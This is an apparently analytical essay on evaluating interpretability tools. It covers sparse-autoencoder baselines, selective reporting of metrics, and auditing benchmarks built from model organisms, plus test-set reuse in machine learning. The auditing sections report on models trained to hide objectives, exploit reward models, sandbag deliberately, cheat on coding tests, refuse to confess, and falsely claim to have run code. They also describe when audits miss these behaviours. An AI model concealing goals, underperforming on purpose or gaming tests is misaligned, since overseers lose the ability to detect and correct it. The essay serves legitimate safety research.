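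Sam Marks, who developed SHIFT with colleagues, objected that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes an advantage on new data, because the test depends on a separate assumption that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. He thinks a fairer test would let people read the latents and exclude the irrelevant ones, as SHIFT does. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that he would have accepted a slightly lower score, but that such a large gap implied the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

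Their disagreement is partly about what SAEs are for. The linear probe is clearly the better tool for detecting harmful requests. But when an SAE is used to find out which concepts a model uses, a low score doesn't necessarily mean the SAE failed, because the model may not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept.

### SAEs with random parts

A baseline can also show how much of a score depends on what an SAE has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at or near random values. In one variant, they left the decoder's directions random and trained only the encoder, which sets when each latent is active. In another, they left the encoder's directions random. In a third, "soft-frozen" variant, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random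 starting point.

These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160 unless the table gives another value:

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent (L0 of 225) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
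| RAVEL | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 (L0 of 320) | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The paper's summary states that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is mostly true of the soft-frozen variant, which can learn a good deal. If r is a latent's random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the latent may move to

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

Its similarity to u is then 0.6. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can move a long way towards a real feature. The variants with fully frozen parts did clearly worse on reconstruction and RAVEL.

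Sparse probing is the exception. The frozen decoder's result is unsurprising because the probe uses only the latents' activity and the encoder was free to learn. This agrees with Chanin's finding that shuffling a decoder barely changes the score. The frozen encoder's score of 0.65 is more troubling. Korznikov and colleagues explain that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. A sparse probing score of 0.70 should therefore be compared with 0.65 rather than with 0.50, the score expected from guessing.

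They also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance. But TopK SAEs recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent.

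These figures are compatible because the SAEs found many of the most common features and almost none of the rest. The most frequent feature could appear in one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, so missing a rare one hardly affects the reconstruction error. Under the paper's distribution, the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features account for 50 to 59 per cent of all appearances.

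Rarity is only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 while still reconstructing about 67 per cent of the variance. The ranking of designs also conflicts with *SynthSAEBench*, where Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best. The rankings probably differ because the features here were independent, so the Matryoshka design had no hierarchy to exploit. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

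### Where SAEs do better

A latent can respond to a concept without having much effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes an "output score" that measures whether a latent promotes the words one would expect from its direction. Removing latents with low output scores raised the average steering success of the rest. As a control, the paper also removed random sets of the same size. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer.

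Jørgensen and Hansen applied this idea to AxBench's scoring. They matched latents to the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They tuned the method on one layer of Gemma-2-9B and seven forums, and held out another layer and four forums. On several forums, the SAEs then steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had averaged about 0.6 in AxBench, but still worse than prompting.

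This rebuttal is weaker than it appears. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested whether an SAE could produce them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the latents that best matched a tag and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. Prompting scored higher on their labels too, which suggests that the concepts were easier. But easier concepts can't explain the whole improvement, because on the concept rating alone the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed. Some latents steer well, but a user may not find one for the concept they want.

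SAEs have also done well against a demanding baseline. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the "Mary and John" sentences on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. They calculated a direction for each name directly from labelled sentences:

direction for "Mary" = average activation when the answer is Mary − overall average activation

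Some newer SAEs, trained without these labels, edited names in the model's activations about as well as the labelled directions did. But the most successful SAEs were trained on sentences from the task itself, so the result does not show that a general-purpose SAE would do as well.

Another reply is that the tests evaluate SAEs on the wrong task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results concern concepts researchers had named beforehand. An SAE, which needs no labels, might instead reveal an unexpected factor that biases a model's decisions. The question-mark latent found at DeepMind is a small example.

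Judging whether SAEs help researchers discover problems also requires a baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed the punctuation cue through an SAE latent, but later found that an ordinary probe could also have led them to it. A fair test would give one group SAEs and another group simpler tools, then compare how many real, previously unknown problems each group found in the same time.

### Choosing which results to report

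Fair baselines do not help if a paper leaves out the comparisons it lost. Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, and eight metrics rank them independently, with no ties. The number of ways the new method can win none, one or two of the eight is 1, 8 and 28, out of 2⁸ = 256 possible outcomes. Therefore

P(new method wins at least three) = 1 − (1 + 8 + 28)/256 = 219/256 ≈ 86%

This probability applies to a method chosen before the comparison, such as one the team has just invented. If a win by either method counts, the probability is 100 per cent, because one of the two must win at least four.

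| Metrics won by the new method | Probability if the methods are equal |
|---|---|
| At least 3 | 86% |
| At least 4 | 64% |
| At least 5 | 36% |
| At least 6 | 14% |
| All 8 | 0.4% |

A paper that reports only three winning metrics looks convincing, even if its method is no better than the baseline. If the method has an even chance of winning on each of eight independent metrics, it has a one in eight chance of winning on all three metrics the team names in advance. If the team chooses which metrics to report after seeing the results, it has an 86 per cent chance of finding at least three wins.

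Real metrics are not fully independent. If all eight always agreed, the new method would win on all of them or none, and its chance of winning on at least three would fall to 50 per cent. But the metrics barely agreed when Chanin compared similar SAEs, so comparisons that test small design changes are closer to the independent case.

Matryoshka SAEs ranked first among seven architectures on five of SAEBench's eight metrics. If all seven were equally good and the metrics were independent, some architecture would win at least five metrics about 1.6 per cent of the time. Readers can calculate this themselves because they have all eight results. The true figure is higher because the metrics share datasets, but the result is still much stronger evidence than five wins in a paper that doesn't mention the other three metrics.

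Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect in *The Benchmark Lottery* with real scores from an earlier generation of language models. They averaged the scores of about 55 models over every possible set of four tasks from the eight language tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. Six different models came first across the 70 sets, and almost 60 of the 70 ordered rankings of the top three models differed.

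Several teams could therefore have truthfully reported the best average on four tasks. Roughly 49 of the models never came first on any set, so choosing the tasks could not make every model look best. Some models may really have been better at particular tasks, which means the changes were not necessarily due to noise. Dehghani and colleagues warn that the problem is worse in fields without agreed benchmarks, such as recommender systems, where researchers can choose tasks that suit their model. A fixed suite such as SAEBench removes much of that freedom, but only if papers report results for the whole suite.

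### Opportunity is not evidence

None of these calculations shows that interpretability researchers have hidden unfavourable scores. Sharkey and colleagues describe circuit researchers choosing easy tasks, but those researchers did so openly. A documented case of hidden scores comes from outside interpretability, where developers privately tested many model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

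The evidence within the field is indirect. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two papers that had found SAEs unhelpful on practical tasks, and called this number surprisingly low. Researchers may have left failures unpublished, or few may have run a fair test. Smith and colleagues wrote that their findings were not a good fit for a paper and released them as an informal post. A survey of only formal papers would miss these findings, even though they are public.

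Some researchers have also publicly corrected their earlier findings. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post that accompanied the 113-dataset paper, calls the results "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post. The paper also reports that proper baselines overturned some of the team's early conclusions that favoured SAEs.

Measuring selective reporting would take a different kind of study, such as comparing papers with plans registered before the experiments or surveying authors about results they left out. SAEBench also allows a more direct check, since anyone can compute whichever of its eight metrics a paper omits if the paper's SAEs are public. If the missing scores were consistently worse than the published ones across many papers, that would be strong evidence of selective reporting. The absence of a few scores is not strong evidence by itself, because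 a team may skip a metric that takes too much compute or does not suit its model.

### What a full report would disclose

A paper that proposes a new SAE could answer most of these doubts by describing everything its authors tried. An invented example might include the following:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Tasks | All eight SAEBench scores at every L0, and two steering tasks that the team dropped after a pilot |
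| Tuning budget | 30 settings each for the new and old designs, with the rule for choosing between them |
| Seeds | Five training runs of each final design, with every score and not only the average |
| Baseline effort | Results for prompting, difference in means and logistic regression, with the same labelled examples and a similar amount of work on each |

Korznikov and colleagues would add the scores of SAEs with random parts, so that readers can see how much of a result depends on learning. It would also help if teams published predictions before running the suite, such as "The new SAE will improve RAVEL and absorption but not reconstruction." *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that researchers should state claims in this kind of form, which an experiment could prove wrong.

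Baseline effort is the hardest item to report fairly. Trying thirty settings for each design can still favor the inventors' own SAE, because they know which of its settings matter and may waste half the search on the other design. A simple method may also need a new idea more than extra tuning. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment, the SAE win rate fell by more than half when they gave the baseline a better way to read the whole text. No search over the settings of a last-token probe would have found that improvement.

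## Reusing models with planted behaviours

Ordinary language models come with no known correct answers to check an investigator's findings against, so some researchers train a model to behave in an unusual way, then test whether a tool helps an investigator identify that behaviour. If they trained the model to flatter its users, for example, the correct finding is flattery. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

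The answer key for a model with a planted behaviour covers only what the researchers meant to plant. It leaves out the mechanism behind the behaviour and the other changes that training made to the network. Reusing the same models can also give misleading results, because developers may know the answers, their tools may detect by-products of the training instead of the behaviour, and a handful of behaviours may not represent the rest.

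### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, investigators try to discover a model's planted behaviour without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, and the techniques available included SAEs.

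Three successes in four attempts give an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 99 per cent for the true success rate. The game showed that blinded investigators can find a hidden objective, but not precisely how often they would or how much SAEs contributed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that researchers cannot repeat an auditing game with people who know the answer. Suppose an SAE shows 500 active latents, only one of which is relevant, and an investigator has time to examine ten. A blinded investigator choosing at random would include the relevant latent 2 per cent of the time. Someone who has read that the model exploits reward models would choose it first.

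Bricken, Wang and colleagues made the game repeatable in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) by replacing the human teams with AI agents. An agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last one, but the people who build its tools still know the answer and can choose prompts or filters that reveal it. A newer agent's training data may also include the published answer.

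Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) reused the planted objective in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained a small add-on on about 600 other models with planted behaviours, so that it makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They then attached it to an open replica of the 2025 model and asked 100 general questions. The model described 16 of 52 related behaviours, compared with two without the add-on. It never stated the objective behind them, which the human teams had been looking for.

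Another of their tests shows how knowing the answer can influence a tool's design. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues trained models to underperform deliberately, and the investigators could not reliably identify them. Shenoy and colleagues found that one version of their add-on did better on two of these models when its training included other examples of sandbagging, and they used that version for the reported test. It described sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of responses on the sandbagging models, compared with 15.8 per cent on models planted with other behaviours. The original investigators could not have compared versions this way, because they did not know which models were sandbagging. The choice may have been good, but only tests on new sandbagging models could show how much of the advantage carries over.

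### What AuditBench found

AuditBench, released in February 2026, turned the auditing game into a reusable suite. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the visible tests.

The suite covers 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways. Transcript-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The models were then trained not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

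The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model, with or without an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if a language model judges that any guess matches. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
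| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

In each of the three best tools, a second language model generates many varied prompts. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than plain chat. All three are black-box tools, which use only the text a model produces. White-box tools, which read or change its activations, were less successful, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

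| Planting method | Training against confession | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Transcripts | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Across the suite, SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model, but a researcher who tested only the document-trained models with weaker training against confession would have concluded that white-box tools help. In one of those models, plain chat exposed a planted scepticism of AI regulation in one run out of 16, and adding an SAE raised the number to eight.

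Sometimes a tool surfaced the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. On the model that cheats at programming, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A low score can therefore reflect a weak agent rather than a weak tool.

The best black-box tool was also sensitive to the planting method. Making the model continue raw text succeeded on 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs for the two groups of document-trained models. Since each group makes up a quarter of the suite, the overall 58.0 per cent implies an average of only about 31 per cent on transcript-trained models. If w is the share of document-trained models in a suite, the expected score is

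score = 84.6w + 31.4(1 − w)

This gives AuditBench's 58.0 per cent when w is one half, but the same tool would score 44.7 per cent if w were one quarter. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool's success on document-trained models is consistent with the format of those models' training. A model that learned about its behaviour from documents is likely to reveal it when it writes more of them.

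Small leads on the suite also depend on which other methods a paper includes. Shenoy and colleagues report 59 per cent for their add-on and 53 per cent for the next-best method. The 53 per cent matches the score of the tool that makes the model write the user's messages. The lead would be about one point over continuing raw text, which scored 58.0 per cent.

*Pando* (2026) raises the more basic objection that AuditBench does not limit how many questions the investigator can ask, and that a model may reveal its behaviour in its answers. Chat alone succeeds in more than a third of runs. A high score for an agent with a white-box tool is therefore evidence for the tool only if it exceeds what the agent could have scored by asking questions.

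### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

White-box tools may do well on some planted models because the training leaves unusually clear marks. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models that had received further training on a single subject or habit. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and calculated the average change in activations at each of the first five tokens:

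dⱼ = average of (activation at token j after training − activation at token j before)

In one case, the extra training had taught a model false facts about baking cakes. The web text was not chosen for any connection with cakes, but when the researchers translated d into words, they got terms such as "culinary". When they added d to the model's activations during an ordinary conversation, the model began writing baking instructions.

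An AI agent that was given this information, and could send five prompts to the two versions of each model, identified the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of 33 models. With the information but no prompts, it succeeded on 82 per cent. The best agent without the information succeeded on only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting by the model to its training data, which is different from a developer overfitting a task suite. If every training text is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the trained model's activation that lies along d with the corresponding part from the original model:

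h(new) = P h(before) + (I − P) h(after)

Here P keeps only the part of an activation along d, and I − P keeps everything else. The replacement made all three models worse at predicting the cake-style training data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the bias towards cakes helped only on the training data. In the third, training had changed the activations so much that almost any replacement did some damage.

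Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. A tool that finds planted behaviours by reading d may therefore fail on behaviours learned during broader training.

Minder and colleagues recommend diluting the narrow data with unrelated text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten narrow ones greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 when describing the training. But dilution also made some models learn the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model, so part of the drop may have come from a weaker behaviour. AuditBench has a similar limitation, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the strength of a behaviour across training methods.

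### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) held strength nearly constant in *The Model Organism Lottery*, released in July 2026. They planted three harmless habits in models with about one billion parameters: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They measured strength as the share of relevant prompts on which a model showed its habit:

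strength = responses showing the habit / responses to relevant prompts

They then adjusted the training until seven methods produced similar shares. Apart from a few slightly weaker cake models, every model came within 6 percentage points of a reference model with the same behaviour.

This produced 61 models. The researchers made another 96 by distillation, in which a fresh "student" model learns a behaviour from the outputs of a "teacher". They tested the models with several white-box tools, including activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

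| Models tested | Habits the activation oracle identified |
|---|---|
| Directly trained, all methods | 41.1% |
| Directly trained, habit built into an original training stage | 10.8% |
| Students, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of preference-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Preference training teaches a model to favour one answer over another. For the models in the second row, the researchers rewrote or added to the base model's original preference data, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. They suggest that student models are harder to interpret because they are trained on a teacher model's ordinary-sounding outputs, not on the stilted text that planted the behaviour.

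A developer could therefore make the same tool look successful or nearly useless by choosing how to plant the behaviour. No simple correction would fix this, because the ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Luck in training is unlikely to explain these differences. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, the results barely changed. However, those models were already hard to read, which left less room for the results to vary.

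Diluting the training data with unrelated examples was not a dependable remedy either. When half the data was unrelated, the activation oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' findings, perhaps because Szablewski and colleagues kept the planted behaviour equally strong after diluting the data.

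The experiment used small models and only three habits, none of them harmful, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models. The main finding, which doesn't depend on those percentages, is that two models can show the same habit equally often and still differ greatly in how easily a tool can read it.

### A partial replication

In October, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reran two of the white-box audits on 19 of the released Lottery models in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They did not retrain the models, so their study checks the measurements but not how the models were made. They also tested how much of its general ability each model had kept.

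One of the audits used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activations directly into words. This produced more habit-related words for models that had stayed closer to their original version. The rank correlation was 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with the quality of ordinary conversation. If the 19 models were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the higher correlation would be roughly 0.5 to 0.9, but the models share three habits, so the true uncertainty is larger.

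Two of the cake models showed their habit on about 71 per cent of relevant prompts, but one was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens found fewer relevant words in the damaged model, although heavier damage might have been expected to leave a clearer mark. A benchmark built from such models could make a tool look worse than it would be on a working product.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in 163 medical models and looked for them with a tool similar to the logit lens. The tool revealed more of the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models that conversed better (−0.40). These are only correlations, so they cannot show that preserving a model's abilities makes its behaviour easier to read.

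Wang and colleagues recommend moving a model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q)W(original) + qW(trained)

The value of q sets how much of the change from training the model keeps, from none at 0 to all at 1. In one model with an age bias, a q of 0.8 restored some medical accuracy and left the bias as strong as before. The researchers propose accepting a model for research only if it keeps its general abilities and sounds natural, but warn that these criteria are proxies too. Under Goodhart's law, optimizing for them could produce models that pass the checks without being more realistic.

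### When the answer key may be wrong

An answer key is only useful if the model has the behaviour it lists. Kane, Jiao and colleagues checked 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria before using them in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026). A model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the unmodified model, with the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

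Only seven of the 13 models passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, defer to users' mistakes and favour Russia. AuditBench still counts a run as a failure if the investigator doesn't report flattery in a model that barely flatters more than the original.

These were smaller, transcript-trained versions based on Qwen3-14B, not the 56 Llama models behind AuditBench's main results. On the Llama models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that every planted behaviour was stronger than in the unmodified model. A model could also fail the later test even if the planting had an effect. One that flattered on 90 per cent of prompts would fail if the original did so on 80 per cent, and one with a subtle political bias might rarely exceed the 50 per cent threshold. The screening is a reason to measure the behaviour in each version of a model before relying on its label.

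### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

AuditBench's 56 models contain only 14 distinct behaviours, and 12 of the models were also used to develop its tools. Replacing a behaviour on which a tool always succeeds with one on which it always fails would lower the tool's overall score by 100/14, or about 7 points, which is more than the six-point lead Shenoy and colleagues reported.

The choice of behaviours can also change which tool looks better. With plain chat, the agent found the model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but its deference to users' mistakes in only 17. With summaries from Petri, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Plain chat did better across the whole suite, but Petri could have done better on a suite with more behaviours like deference.

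Running the agent more often on each model does not solve this. If s is the standard deviation, across behaviours, of one tool's lead over another, then with B behaviours

standard error of the average lead ≈ s / √B

If s is 25 points, an invented but plausible figure, and there are 14 behaviours, the standard error is 6.7 points. A six-point lead would be weak evidence that the tool would also win on 14 new behaviours, even after thousands of runs.

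Direct evidence differs considerably between the three problems with reuse:

| Problem | Direct test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Compare tools built by people who know the answers with tools built by people who do not | No measured inflation, though Shenoy and colleagues chose a version of their tool using known answers |
| Tools that detect by-products of training | Plant the same behaviour equally strongly in different ways | Strong, from the Lottery's 61 models and their students |
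| Too few behaviours | Score existing tools on new behaviours planted in the same way | Indirect, from tools that change places between behaviours |

The strong evidence is about what the tools respond to. Neither AuditBench nor the Lottery tested whether developers had gradually tuned their tools to these by-products, and an activation oracle could be sensitive to them without such tuning.

### Testing tools on natural behaviour

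In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues did not plant any behaviours. They looked for odd behaviour in existing models and found out what caused it by editing the prompts.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B usually answered that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. An investigating agent suspected that the parameter names, "max" and "min", had caused the error. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one.

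Each experiment provides an answer to a yes-or-no question: would this edit change the behaviour? The researchers compared how often the behaviour occurred before and after the edit:

effect = |rate after the edit − rate before|

They counted an effect of at least 50 percentage points as a yes and one of at most 15 as a no, and discarded anything in between. With 30 responses to each prompt, chance typically shifts the measured effect by up to about 13 points, so noise alone would rarely turn a no into a yes.

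They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the answers from the original conversation, either without a white-box tool or with one of three: activation oracles, SAEs, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions for either of the two models studied. Having another AI agent spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool did not help either.

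Planted behaviours may be easier for these tools to find because they seem out of place. If a model is secretly trained to hint at the word "leaf", an investigator can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. In the coding example, however, the cause was already in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but did not link the two. For edits that did change the behaviour, the description-writing tool explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

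However, the task and the source of the behaviour both changed. AuditBench's agent has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas in Opus's task the behaviour was already known and Opus had to predict the effect of an edit. Opus could also read the conversation, which may have left little for a tool to add. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow tools that change activations, because these could come close to running the experiment that supplied the answer. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running that experiment, so nobody knows what a perfect tool would score.

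Kane and colleagues obtained a more positive result on natural behaviour, using a method that does not interpret activations. They trained a small, random fraction of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already had the behaviour to pick it up faster. They measured

recovery = behaviour after training a fraction of the weights / behaviour after training all of them

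An earlier search over many prompts found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 per cent of the weights, recovery was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours.

Here the answer key depends on the earlier search, which could have missed a rare behaviour. The method also requires someone to suspect the behaviour beforehand, so it could not replace the open-ended search in an auditing game. To test whether planting itself makes white-box tools look better, researchers would have to set the same task on planted and natural behaviours, with the same investigator and question limit.

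## What mainstream machine learning found about reusing test sets

Interpretability researchers have many opportunities to overfit their task suites, but the direct measurements of adaptive overfitting come from mainstream machine learning. In 2014 and 2015, theorists worked out how badly reusing a test set could distort its results. From 2019 onwards, researchers checked some of the most heavily used test sets and found far less overfitting than the theoretical worst case.

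### How fast the error can grow

Suppose a team fixes k models in advance and scores them all on the same n test examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score will be within

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

of that model's true accuracy. With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, ε is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. The error grows roughly as the square root of (ln k)/n, so testing more models costs very little.

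The formula no longer applies when the team uses earlier scores to decide what to test next. The error can then grow as the square root of k/n, so with 10,000 examples it can reach about 10 percentage points after a hundred queries.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that reaches this rate on a yes-or-no task. The attacker submits k lists of random answers, keeps the lists that score above 50 per cent, and lets those lists vote on each example. With 4,000 examples, a random list typically misses 50 per cent by about 0.8 points, so the lists the attacker keeps average about 50.6 per cent. Each one is almost worthless, but their small advantages add up in the vote. Working through the probabilities gives

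score of the vote ≈ 0.5 + 0.225 √(k/n)

A vote over a thousand lists scores about 61 per cent, whereas the best single list would score only about 52.6 per cent. Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, but that is enough to inflate the test score. On new examples, the vote is right only half the time.

Ordinary model-building can overfit a held-out set, just as submitting random guesses can. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. They then imitated a careful analyst who keeps a variable only if it correlates with the label in the same direction in both sets. A classifier built from 500 such variables scored over 63 per cent on the held-out set, although no classifier could be expected to score above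 50 per cent on new data.

Keeping the test examples secret doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs only the scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract puzzles. By 2024, the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even if the entrants had fixed every submission in advance, the formula would guarantee those scores only to within about 25 points.

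### Two algorithms that limit what a score reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which answers queries without revealing much about the held-out data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the held-out set:

- If the two differ by less than a threshold T plus a small random amount, it reports the training accuracy.
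- Otherwise, it reports the held-out accuracy with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget B.
- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose T is 4 points. If a model scores 82 per cent in training and 80 on the held-out set, the team sees 82 and learns only that the two scores are close. If the held-out score is 70, the team sees 70 with a little noise added and uses up one unit of its budget. The noise stops the team from working out how individual examples affect the score. The technique comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record.

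The algorithm can answer a very large number of queries because it limits only those that reveal overfitting. On the random data, it reported accuracies within about 4 points of the true 50 per cent. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables weakly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier. However, a tolerance of 4 points would hide many of the small gains researchers usually want to measure. The experiment also used looser settings than the mathematical guarantee requires.

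Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, protects only the best score on a leaderboard. It has a step size η and works as follows:

- If a new model's error is lower than the best so far by more than η, the leaderboard publishes the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, it repeats the old best.

Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best error so far is 20 per cent. A model with an error of 19.4 per cent gets the answer "20", and one with an error of 18.2 per cent gets "18". The published error can fall by a full step only about a hundred times, so most submissions reveal very little about the test set. When Blum and Hardt ran their voting attack against a version of the Ladder, it gained only a small advantage.

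That version needs no fixed step. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds

s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, across the test examples, of the difference between the new model's errors and the old one's. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a platform for prediction competitions. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

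Later work found weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported a flaw that causes severe overfitting on small test sets.

The table compares how the worst-case error grows. The rate for noisy answers comes from the summary in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019). The figures assume 10,000 test examples and leave out constants, so they show roughly how the error grows and don't predict its actual size.

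| How the team gets its scores | Error grows as | 100 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models fixed in advance | √((ln k)/n) | 2 points | 3 points |
| Adaptive, exact scores | √(k/n) | 10 points | 100 points |
| Adaptive, noisy scores | k^(1/4)/√n | 3 points | 10 points |
| Adaptive, Ladder (best score only) | ((ln k)/n)^(1/3) | 8 points | 10 points |

### What happened to real test sets

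Most leaderboards use neither algorithm and publish exact scores. If the worst case were typical, popular test sets would have become useless within a few years.

In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested the effect of reusing test sets by building new ones for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, collections of labelled photographs with ten and a thousand classes respectively. Researchers had been competing on both for almost a decade. The team collected images from the same sources as the originals, followed the original labelling instructions, and scored existing models on the new test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

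Those drops look like overfitting, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Straight lines described the relation between old and new accuracy well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

On CIFAR-10, a model that led another by 5 points on the old images would lead by about 8.5 points on the new ones. If later models' gains had come from tuning on the old images, their leads should have shrunk on the new ones.

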